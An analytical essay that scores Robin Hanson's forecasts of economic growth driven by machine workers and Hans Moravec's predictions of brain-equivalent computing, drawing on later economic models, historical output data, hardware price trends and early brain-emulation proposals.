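Later economists have kept the growth result while dropping several of Hanson's assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out technological progress and falling hardware prices. They estimate that each AI worker needs about $15,000 of hardware to match a human brain's computing power. At that price, once AI can do any job, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by more than 30% a year just by building more AI workers. If equipment wears out at about 30% a year, the economy has to save about 40% to grow that fast. The estimate of the brain's computing power is the weak point. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

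Erdil and Besiroglu also show that jobs only humans can do might matter more than Hanson's 27-month example suggests. In his equation, plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If different kinds of work are harder to substitute for each other, the human jobs become a bottleneck. In one of their examples, humans keep 10% of tasks and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest. Output rises a hundredfold and then stops, unless technology improves or people get through more of the remaining work.

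Korinek and Suh come closest to Hanson's story about wages. They split work into tasks of different complexity, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Capital in their model builds up gradually and wears out at 10% a year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before it is complete, and growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. So the rise and sudden fall in wages don't depend on Hanson's assumption that capital can be built instantly and never wears out.

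After the collapse, however, wages in Korinek and Suh's main scenarios level off, because a unit of capital always does the same amount of work as a unit of labour in any task that machines can do. In Hanson's model, machine workers keep getting cheaper, so wages keep falling.

In another of their scenarios, machines quickly take over many tasks but still can't do a long tail of others. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year as capital builds up and human labour becomes scarce again. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that Hanson's second regime had arrived permanently. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to the level of the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people.

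According to Trammell and Korinek, once machines and people are interchangeable, wages fall if the growth rate of general technology is lower than the growth rate of robot productivity multiplied by the exponent on equipment. With Hanson's 1% for general technology and an exponent of one third, wages fall whenever robot productivity grows faster than 3% a year. Hanson assumed that computers improve by 35% a year. His prediction of falling wages therefore depends on computing improving much faster than everything else, but it would still hold if progress in computing slowed considerably.

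Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. He assumes that computing can eventually do all valuable work and that its supply grows without limit. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing needed to replace them. This is close to Hanson's second regime, where a wage equals what a machine worker has to earn. Labour's share of income also goes to zero, as the human share does in Hanson's model. For example, if machines do as much work as all people combined, at the same pay for the same work, people get half of total income. When machines do 99 times as much, people get 1%, even if nobody's pay has changed.

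But in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so workers as a whole must earn at least that much in a competitive economy outside the zone. Some individuals can still lose, especially when machines learn the last task that a particular skill was good for.

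The proof works because workers in Restrepo's model need only their own skills to produce. In Hanson's model, they also need factories and other capital, and their output is limited by something like land. If they moved to a zone of their own, they would have to outbid the owners of machine workers for that capital and land. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of things like land and energy.

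## Dates for faster growth drawn from economic history

The growth model estimates how fast an economy with machine workers would grow, but not when that growth would start. In 1998 Hanson used economic history to estimate dates by two methods, one based on growth modes and the other on the supply of capital. The results were about a century apart.

### Two million years of output

Economists have estimates of world product for only the last century or two. In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long used population estimates to extend them back to one million BC. When most people live close to subsistence, extra output mostly feeds extra people, so he could infer output per person from the rate of population growth.

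Hanson kept De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced the older part, which relied on speculation from 1960, with newer estimates that drew on genetics. These put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 estimates of world product, each expressed as the number of people it could have supported at subsistence.

### Fitting the growth modes

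If one savings account holds $1,000 and grows at 1% a year, and another holds $1 and grows at 10%, their total grows at less than 1.3% a year for the first forty years. Anyone who watched only the total then would miss the small account. The small account overtakes the large one after 81 years, and forty years later the total is growing at 9.7% a year.

Hanson saw economic history in much the same way. Some part of the economy is nearly always growing much faster than the rest, but it usually slows down as it gets large. Very rarely, such a part keeps growing just as fast and raises the whole economy's growth rate.

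Hanson first tried adding up four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The sum missed the data by 1.8% on average. The first, second and fourth terms are easy to recognise as hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, the largest from about 1730 to 1903, was harder to interpret. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum can't produce a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution.

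He therefore preferred to join three exponentials with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. Economists use it for inputs that can partly replace each other, and the name means that the ease of replacing one with another is the same in any mix. For an old mode x and a new mode y, it is

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger power makes the switch to the new, faster mode more sudden, and a power close to zero makes it very gradual. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with y^a / (x^a + y^a) as the weight on the new mode. In the savings example, that weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 51 years. With a power of 0.1 instead of 1, this would take ten times as long.

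The CES version differed from the data by 1.7% on average. For comparison, Hanson added a mode before the three human ones, the growth of the largest animal brains, because an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin before humanlike brains existed.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over the mode before | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | 16 (of brain size) | |
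| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming and hunting competed for the same land and workers, which fits the high power and the sharp switch between them. Industry and farming helped each other, so their transition is very slow. By the formula, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1806 to 2234, with the 2020 crossover as the halfway point.

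In March 2000, Hanson posted a draft that put the crossover at 2019. Hal Finney, a fellow list member, asked whether farming could still be larger than industry and doubted that industry could double output every 6.3 years. Hanson replied that halfway through a transition, growth is only half of what it will be at the end. This fits the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century, since the curve gives doubling times of about 16 years for 1975 and 12.5 years for 2020.

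In the May version, he addressed farming by writing that much of the non-farming economy must still belong to the "old" mode. This makes the crossover hard to observe directly, because no statistic divides a car factory into old-mode and new-mode parts. A scorer can only check whether total output follows the curve.

Hanson looked for what the industrial mode might consist of by finding things that already doubled every 6 to 15 years when the whole economy still took about a century to double. Scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode is about specialists sharing knowledge.

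### Reading off the next mode

Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble past ones in how much faster the new mode grows and in how many times output doubles before it arrives.

To estimate the next doubling time, Hanson divided the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each past speedup. The results were 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

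He had more trouble estimating the dates. If industry raised output by as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of animal brains instead gave 2072. He also tried counting a mode's doublings only from when it became dominant, which for industry is 2020. Output doubled about 7.6 times while farming dominated, and the same number of industrial doublings, at 6.3 years each, would end in about 2067. This method gives 2075 based on hunting and 2120 based on brains.

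In the version he preferred, every date still in the future depended on either treating animal brains as a precedent for the economy or counting from 2020. Both choices are defensible, but the most literal count would have produced a forecast that had already failed.

### Trying the method on the past

Hanson tested both curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting how much output would grow over the next century. The actual increase was 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold, and the CES curve gave 22-fold. The CES curve also put the crossover in about 2060 instead of 2020, though its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost the same as before. Hanson concluded that the method was less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

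That test covers growth within a transition already under way in 1900, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict a new mode. A rough check is to apply the method to the industrial revolution, using only the table's figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's 909-year doubling time by the two earlier speedups gives a doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years for the next mode, close to the 6.3 that Hanson found. But industry would not have taken over until about AD 3230 if farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, or about AD 9700 if farming had lasted as many as brains.

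These misses are smaller when measured in doublings of the farming economy, at about 1.3 and 8.4. At the industrial economy's pace, that many doublings would take 8 and 53 years. One trial can't show much, but it supports Hanson's view that his estimates of growth speeds are better than his estimates of dates.

### The supply of capital

Hanson's paper dated 30 March 1998 uses none of this. It starts from the supply of and demand for capital, by which he meant anything that helps make products people want, including skills. Technology determines which investment projects are possible, and human patience determines how much people will save to pay for them. Hanson assumed that evolution had more or less fixed this patience.

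In his model, investors want a return of 3% a year for waiting, plus one percentage point for every 1% growth in consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer later need a higher return to save now. In 1995 consumption per person was growing at 2%, so they wanted 5%. Population was growing at 1.4%, so the economy as a whole was growing at 3.4%. Dividing 3.4 by 5 gives an adjusted savings rate of 68%. This rate is the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps.

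The same calculation gives 13% for 1750, 34% for 1825 and 50% for 1905. If S is the adjusted savings rate and n is population growth, the equations combine into

total growth = S × (3% − n) / (1 − S)

With population growing 1.4% a year, the economy grows 6.4% a year when S is 80%, 14% when it is 90% and 30% when it is 95%. The growth rate rises without limit as S approaches 100%. S had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1825, and at that pace it would reach 100% in about 2155. Hanson gave the date as "near" 2150. His trend has only four points, and the earliest rests on data from two countries.

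He then asked whether one new technology could bring the date forward, and thought it unlikely, partly because investors compete. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it some very profitable projects, but rivals had earlier spent heavily in the race to win that position. Investors enter such races as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and their spending uses up most of the extra profit. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To make growth explode, it would have to improve even the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving nearly all projects.

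The other reason was bottlenecks. Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, trained people and regulatory approval, and the one that improves most slowly holds back the rest. Computers were quickly getting cheaper, but experts who understood both computers and a particular business were not. Even free electricity generation would change little at first, because customers pay mostly for delivery. Hanson concluded that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that fast growth would more likely come from the combined effect of all new technologies over a century and a half.

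The paper reached a later date because it extended a slow trend from the industrial era and did not allow for another jump like the ones that started farming and industry. The growth-mode method assumes such a jump will happen.

Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, a list post that reprinted Hanson's essay "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing", asked how Hanson could reconcile the bottleneck argument with his belief that uploads or some other computer technology might start a new mode. Part of an answer is in the essay, where Hanson wrote that 70% of world income pays for human labour and only a small part goes to land and energy. Nearly every project uses labour, so cheap machine workers would improve even the worst ones. On the list in September 1998, Hanson had already identified a faster-growing labour force as the change that could raise the growth rate. Cheap machine workers would meet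 his requirement for a very broad technology, but slow permits or scarce minerals could still hold up an economy with unlimited workers.

### How the date moved

| Published | Method | When faster growth begins | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 30 March 1998 | Savings trend | In about 150 years | None given |
| Hanson, 5 June 1998 | Growth modes | Within 50 years or so | One month to four years |
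| Hanson, autumn 1998 | Growth modes | Median around 2025 | One to two years |
| Hanson, May 2000 | Growth modes, CES | Within a century | Weeks |
| Hanson, December 2000 | Growth modes, CES | Within a century | Days |
| Hanson's essay in Finney, 2004 | Growth modes | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

The 2025 median appears in the paper on machine intelligence, with a citation to the 1998 version of the growth-mode study and a warning of "large uncertainties". The May 2000 version of that study no longer contains the median. The closest description of the 1998 text is Finney's, which Hanson quoted in a reply on 27 September 1998. Finney wrote that the curve suggested a doubling time of two years "sometime in the next few decades", with a possibly even bigger change a few years later. Hanson didn't correct him, and called the trendline the strongest case he had heard for something like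 a singularity. He added that a theory of the next change would make him much more confident. Finney described the forecast again in October 1999, as a doubling time of one to two years within a few decades. Hanson's only objection was that he trusted such curve fitting more than speculation about nanotechnology and AI.

The jump from years to weeks probably came from Hanson's change of curve, since history looked the same in both years. In the sum of exponentials, the industrial revolution counts as two transitions, a 15-fold speedup followed by a 4-fold one. Applying those to a 15-year doubling time gives one year and four years, while the hunting speedup gives about five weeks and the farming speedup about three. The results run from three weeks to four years, close to the range in the June 1998 post. In the CES version, the industrial revolution is a single 144-fold speedup, and the resulting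 doubling times are all 2.3 weeks or less.

The later change from weeks to days matters much less, because the revised doubling time could count as either. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes it as "roughly two weeks or less".

Hanson also became more cautious about whether the new mode would come at all. In March, Hanson (2000) wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that we "should expect" it within a century. The wording changed to "are likely to see" in April and "may see" in the May abstract. By December, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode "might appear", so scoring the December forecast as a firm prediction would overstate it.

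Hanson sounded more confident again in the 2004 essay. He put the next growth mode within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, presumably because the growth of brains had lasted 16 doublings and industry had already gone through about nine. To show how sudden the change might be, he imagined growth of 6% a year in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. He thought uploads were likely to succeed "within the next half century or so", but he still thought human-level AI could take centuries.

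### Few transitions and poor data

All these forecasts depend on very few past events. Hanson had only three speedups, one of them between animal brains and human hunters, and three numbers can look alike by chance. According to Cold Takes, there is no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

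The ancient data make the problem worse. For populations between 10,000 BC and modern times, De Long and Hanson relied on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, as Open Philanthropy quotes them, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson's hunting era, which covers more than 99% of the two million years, depends on a handful of population estimates. De Long also multiplied recent output by a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four to allow for better products since 1800. That factor accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings that Hanson credited to industry, and Finney said it alarmed him.

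Hanson's revisions show how much the choice of data can matter. In the tables he posted in March 2000, before he replaced the prehistoric figures, hunting had a doubling time of 130,000 years and followed an even slower human mode. The three speedups were about 10, 140 and 140. After he changed the data and replaced the slow early mode with animal brains, they were 152, 246 and 144. He had good reasons for dropping forty-year-old guesses, but the regularity he later called "remarkably consistent" was much weaker before the change. If the next speedup were tenfold, the doubling time would be about seven months instead of two weeks.

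AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that history supports the possibility of much faster growth, and this conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the population figures before 10,000 BC. Doubts about those figures therefore undermine the precision of Hanson's estimates in weeks and days, but not his general claim.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admitted that the data for early periods were "pretty poor" and looked for other evidence. His model implies that growth sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cited archaeologists who had found stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit equally well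 with the main rival to his model, in which growth has been speeding up smoothly all along.

### One smooth curve instead of several modes

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, developed that rival. Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, supposed that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. He estimated B at 0.55 using output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 6.8 and the one after that 4.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 32 years. His full model adds random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

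Output can't become infinite, and Roodman didn't think it would. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output might still rise enormously or collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Open Philanthropy points out.

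Hanson had tried a simple hyperbola himself. It missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his preferred curve of distinct growth modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is not quite fair, because his preferred curve has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola needs at most three, so his would fit better even if there were no distinct modes.

Roodman tested his own curve more strictly. He fitted it to the data before each date and compared the next figure with thousands of simulated histories. Open Philanthropy reports that output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them, and that the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The three high figures in a row support Hanson, because they look much more like the start of a new growth mode than like random noise around a smooth trend.

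Roodman has the advantage on theory. Acceleration follows from standard growth models in which a larger economy produces more ideas and the ideas make it larger still. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's curve has no such explanation. Taken literally, the curve implies that the beginnings of farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, industry's output at that time would have been today's output halved more than 300,000 times, far less than one person produces. Hanson had suggested a more sensible reading, in which a new mode can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size or density. But that reading gives no minimum for the next mode, so it can't be used to predict a date.

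Cold Takes describes growth modes as the main alternative to smooth acceleration in a debate around an essay by Ben Garfinkel. Growth before 1500 may instead have been too irregular to fit either curve, with long stretches that depended on climate, disease and new crops. The surviving evidence is too poor to rule that out. If growth was that irregular, history would still show that it has sped up enormously at least once, but the gaps between past accelerations would be little help in predicting when the next one might come.

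Cold Takes argues that the choice of curve hardly affects the outlook, because both lead to a dramatic acceleration this century. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Hanson and Roodman fitted their curves to much the same history, using many of the same population estimates. The two methods also differ on what happens afterwards. Roodman's curve reaches infinity, and he noted that a continuing series of ever-faster growth modes would too. But Hanson had written in 1999 that, after seeing about four modes, it was "presumptuous" to project dozens more and probably safe to project one or two.

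## Computer power compared with Moravec's forecasts

Moravec's dates for cheap computing depend on how much computing it takes to do a brain's work and how much computing a dollar buys. Both are easier to study than the handful of transitions, spread over two million years, that Hanson used to date faster growth. The amount of computing needed to do a brain's work is still uncertain, but there is a long record of computing prices.

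### From the retina to the whole brain

When Moravec was a student at Stanford, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Computers at the time ran about a million instructions a second, or 1 MIPS.

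To find out how much a brain needs, Moravec compared the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

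1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec compared this to the power of a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers at the time.

Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is much less reliable. In *Mind Children*, he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second, 10,000 times the retina's figure. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave him 100 trillion. But the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and a total of 1 trillion. So even if the retina figure is exactly right, the estimate for the whole brain can vary a hundredfold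 depending on what he scales by.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run about 3 trillion instructions a second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, the implied efficiency would have been one three-hundredth, which would have sounded just as plausible.

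Moravec also based his figure on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Dividing 100 trillion instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His hardware dates therefore apply to an AI with human abilities, and an upload that copies each neuron would probably need more computing power.

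### How his dates moved

Moravec's first estimate, in the early 1970s, was about 1 trillion operations a second. He recalled thirty years later that in 1974 he had thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he no longer expected an Apollo programme for AI, but he thought a supercomputer could have the power in about 20 years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he thought even an AI supercomputer was unlikely, and he began working out when the power would be affordable without one.

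Moravec's forecast date moved from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s and then to 2030, but the machine he had in mind also changed. Its price fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, and the speed he thought it needed rose a hundredfold. The two forecasts from the 1970s are untested, since nobody spent the money on AI. The second was still a good guess about hardware, because the fastest supercomputers could do a few trillion operations a second by 1998.

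In 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the required computing power tenfold. Reaching it should have taken another 3.3 doublings, or almost seven years at the old pace of one doubling every two years. He kept his forecast date of 2030 because computing power was doubling faster. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

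Moravec thought the doubling time might shorten further. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 trillion operations a second at that price would take 26.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, this would have happened around 2017, so his forecast of the 2020s left room for some slowing. He also expected that within about a decade, chips would probably contain a growing number of parts that worked by quantum interference. Instead, manufacturers kept shrinking the ordinary transistor and put more processing units on each chip.

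### What the money bought

Moravec's first forecast from 1988 was that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. He pointed to a machine at Virginia Tech that connected 1,100 dual-processor Apple Macintosh G5 computers and passed 10 trillion in a benchmark test in 2004. It cost about $6 million, or less than $4 million in 1988 money. The forecast came true more than five years before its deadline.

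In 1998 Moravec also predicted that within a decade the biggest supercomputers would exceed his new, higher estimate of the computing power needed. IBM's Roadrunner passed 1,000 trillion operations a second in 2008, ten times that estimate.

The forecast for a $1,000 personal computer takes more care to score. The table uses Moravec's figures for 1990 and 2004, and the makers' launch prices and rated speeds for the rest. The last column adjusts for US consumer prices, which were about 2.7 times as high in January 2025 as in 1988.

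| Year | Machine | Price at the time | Operations a second | Operations a second per $1,000 of 1988 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2004 | Virginia Tech cluster | About $6 million | 10 trillion | 2.7 billion |
| 2017 | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card | $699 | 11 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 2020 | Microsoft Xbox Series X games console | $499 | 12 trillion | 54 trillion |
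| 2025 | Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card | $999 | 56 trillion | 150 trillion |

A graphics card needs a computer around it, but $1,000 in 1988 was worth about $2,060 in 2017, enough to buy both the GTX 1080 Ti and a decent computer. Even without adjusting for inflation, the Xbox, a complete machine, met the target in 2020 at half the price. Either way, the forecast came true about a decade early. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), by the essayist Gwern, calls it "remarkably accurate". Gwern converts the $1,000 to about $2,229 in today's money, but he adjusts from 1998 instead of 1988, the year of the book. Adjusting from 1988 gives roughly $2,800, which makes the target even easier to meet.

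Between 1990 and 2025, the computing that $1,000 could buy doubled about every 16 months on average, before adjusting for inflation. Much of that growth came from the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Progress since the switch has been slower. For graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, the doubling time was 2.5 years, according to a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. This is the figure used earlier to update Hanson's example. Between the two Nvidia cards in the table, the doubling time was 4.4 years.

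### Operations are not all the same

Moravec counted instructions on general-purpose computers, while the makers of graphics cards count arithmetic operations. An ordinary processor with sixteen cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and finishing four instructions per cycle, does 320 billion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of the 1988 target. It can do many more arithmetic operations than that, because some of its instructions work on many numbers at once.

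The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The RTX 5080's 56 trillion operations a second are on 32-bit numbers. On 64-bit numbers, which the standard supercomputer benchmark uses, it does less than 1 trillion, so the 1988 forecast would fail by that measure. It does about 450 trillion on 8-bit numbers and about 900 trillion on 4-bit numbers. All of these figures are theoretical maximums, which real programs usually don't reach.

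Moravec faced this problem with Deep Blue, whose special chips played chess like a 3-million-MIPS computer but which had only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. He rated specialised hardware by how powerful a general-purpose computer would have to be to do the same job. By that standard, most of a graphics chip's rated speed should count here. Moravec based his whole estimate on finding edges in images, which means repeating the same simple, low-precision arithmetic at every point, and graphics chips are best at that kind of work. The 1988 forecast for a $1,000 machine therefore still counts as correct.

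The 1998 forecast that cheap machines would reach 100 trillion operations a second doesn't expire until the end of the 2020s. When the RTX 5080 went on sale, it far exceeded that speed with 8-bit arithmetic but reached just over half of it with 32-bit arithmetic.

Memory is a much bigger problem. Moravec's 1998 paper estimated both the speed and the memory a brain would need, and predicted that "the required hardware" would be cheap in the 2020s. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less. Even at $3 a gigabyte, 100 terabytes of fast memory would cost $300,000.

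Moravec noticed that computers tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he expected customers to keep the two in balance. At that ratio, a computer takes about one second to run through its whole memory. At its rated speed, the RTX 5080 could do it in less than a thousandth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues found the same imbalance in brain simulation, where the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, rather than raw processing power. Moravec's forecast will probably come true for speed, but the complete machine he described is very unlikely to be cheap by 2030.

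### If the brain needs more

Later estimates of the brain's computing power are mostly higher than Moravec's, though not by enough to make his look unreasonable. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second (1,000 trillion) would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure. Carlsmith put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at just under 10%.

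An upload could need far more computing power than an AI, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neuron models that range from simple units, which add up their inputs and fire, to models that track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but only with simplified biology. If a detailed model took 100 million operations a second for each neuron, a brain of 100 billion neurons would need 10^19 operations a second.

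The table shows what each requirement would cost at the RTX 5080's launch price and when $1,000 would be enough to meet it. It counts 32-bit operations and leaves out memory, inflation and the rest of the computer.

| Operations a second needed | Cost in 2025 | $1,000 is enough, if computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | The same, if it doubles every 4.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | $1,800 | 2027 | 2028 |
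| 10^15 | $18,000 | 2035 | 2043 |
| 10^19 | $180 million | 2068 | 2101 |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only 8 to 15 years, because it takes just over three doublings to make up. So Moravec could be quite wrong about the brain and still give a useful date. A hundred-thousandfold error would move the date by 40 years or more, and a price trend extended that far deserves little trust.

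A machine could cost more than $1,000 and still replace a worker. By Hanson's formula, at 6% interest and with prices halving every 2.5 years, an $18,000 machine would have to earn about $6,000 a year, plus the cost of electricity. If 10^15 operations a second are enough, processing power was already cheap enough by 2025 to compete with most workers in rich countries. If 10^19 are needed, the machine would have to earn about $60 million a year.

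### Did Moravec predict only hardware?

*Mind Children* gives 2010 as one of the dates for reaching "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer", where a teraop is a trillion operations a second. The forecast is conditional, starting "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century". Moravec didn't write that anyone would have programmed such a computer to think by 2010. The blog Astral Codex Ten has nevertheless described him as having "predicted human-level AI by 2010", according to *Hans Moravec*, an index of its posts.

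The other quoted date, 2028, comes from the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the same book. The surrounding discussion is mainly about computing power, but the phrase is easy to read as a forecast of human-level machines. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, first gives 2028 as the year when computers would match the brain's processing power, and later treats it as the date for AI with abilities like a person's.

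Moravec also predicted what machines would be able to do with this hardware. *Mind Children* describes a robot that would work alongside people half a century later, around 2038. Moravec expected its reasoning to be "astonishingly better than a human's", and its perception and movement to be about as good as ours. Platt (1995) interviewed him for *Wired* in *Superhumanism* and reported 2040 as Moravec's date for human-level robots. In 1998, Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. He thought it would cover the highest peaks within another half century, and that machines would then be able to talk as intelligently as any person on any subject.

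Moravec's forecasts of human-level machines, for roughly 2038 to 2048, cannot be scored yet. He helped to blur the difference between these dates and his hardware dates by introducing his 2004 account as a history of when he had expected "human level robotic intelligence", although nearly every date in it is for computing power. He expected AI to keep pace with hardware, so the two were closely connected for him.

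### What he says now

After about two decades out of public view, Moravec agreed to an interview in 2026. According to Handley, Moravec told a reporter from *New York* magazine that technology was advancing even faster than expected. A longer retelling in Chinese, 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), reports him saying only that AI is more or less on track and won't take much longer. It presents this as his own words, so it is probably closer to what he said, though translation may have changed some of the meaning.

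Moravec attributed his success partly to luck, and he was surprised by the kind of software that worked. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules they designed, with its abilities and motives written in. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon, developing modern neural networks, which are programs that learn from data through layers of adjustable connections. Moravec didn't take them seriously because they seemed to copy the look of a brain that nobody understood. He now thinks people will have much less control over such systems than he once assumed, since nobody writes their motives line by line.

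## Laboratory progress towards emulating a brain

A cheap enough computer could run an upload only after somebody had copied a brain. Hanson's 1994 essay gave no year for the copying, but several other writers of the period gave years or decades. Laboratories have since tried much of what those writers described.

### Dates from 1989 to 2000

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did the most detailed early arithmetic. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a technical report for Xerox, he wrote that a complete map of the connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". He imagined cutting the brain into about 70,000 sheets, each a thousandth of a millimetre (1 micron) thick, and photographing them with electron microscopes that could tell apart cubes 10 nanometres wide. The number of cubes in a brain is

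1,350 cm³ × 10^12 cubic microns per cm³ × 10^6 cubes per cubic micron = 1.35 × 10^21.

Merkle estimated that 1,000 microscopes could do this in three years. The microscopes would cost about half a billion dollars. The computing would have cost $340 billion at the prices of the day, but he expected computing to get 100 times cheaper every decade, which would reduce that to $34 million after twenty years. He concluded that the whole project should cost less than $1 billion "within one to two decades", or between 1999 and 2009. As a nearer target, he suggested that in perhaps a decade computers should be able to trace every neuron in a cube of tissue 100 microns wide without human help.

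He was least sure about the tracing software. He reasoned that computers would eventually be able to follow neurons from one image to the next because people could already do it by eye, but he admitted that he couldn't tell from this whether it would take a few years or a few centuries. He still judged the software "close" to what programmers could already write.

Joe Strout, who kept a set of web pages about uploading, was more cautious. Strout (1997) wrote in *Directions for the Future* that the technology was "(at least) many decades away". He thought it extremely likely that the first uploaded creature would be an invertebrate, such as a leech or the worm *C. elegans*.

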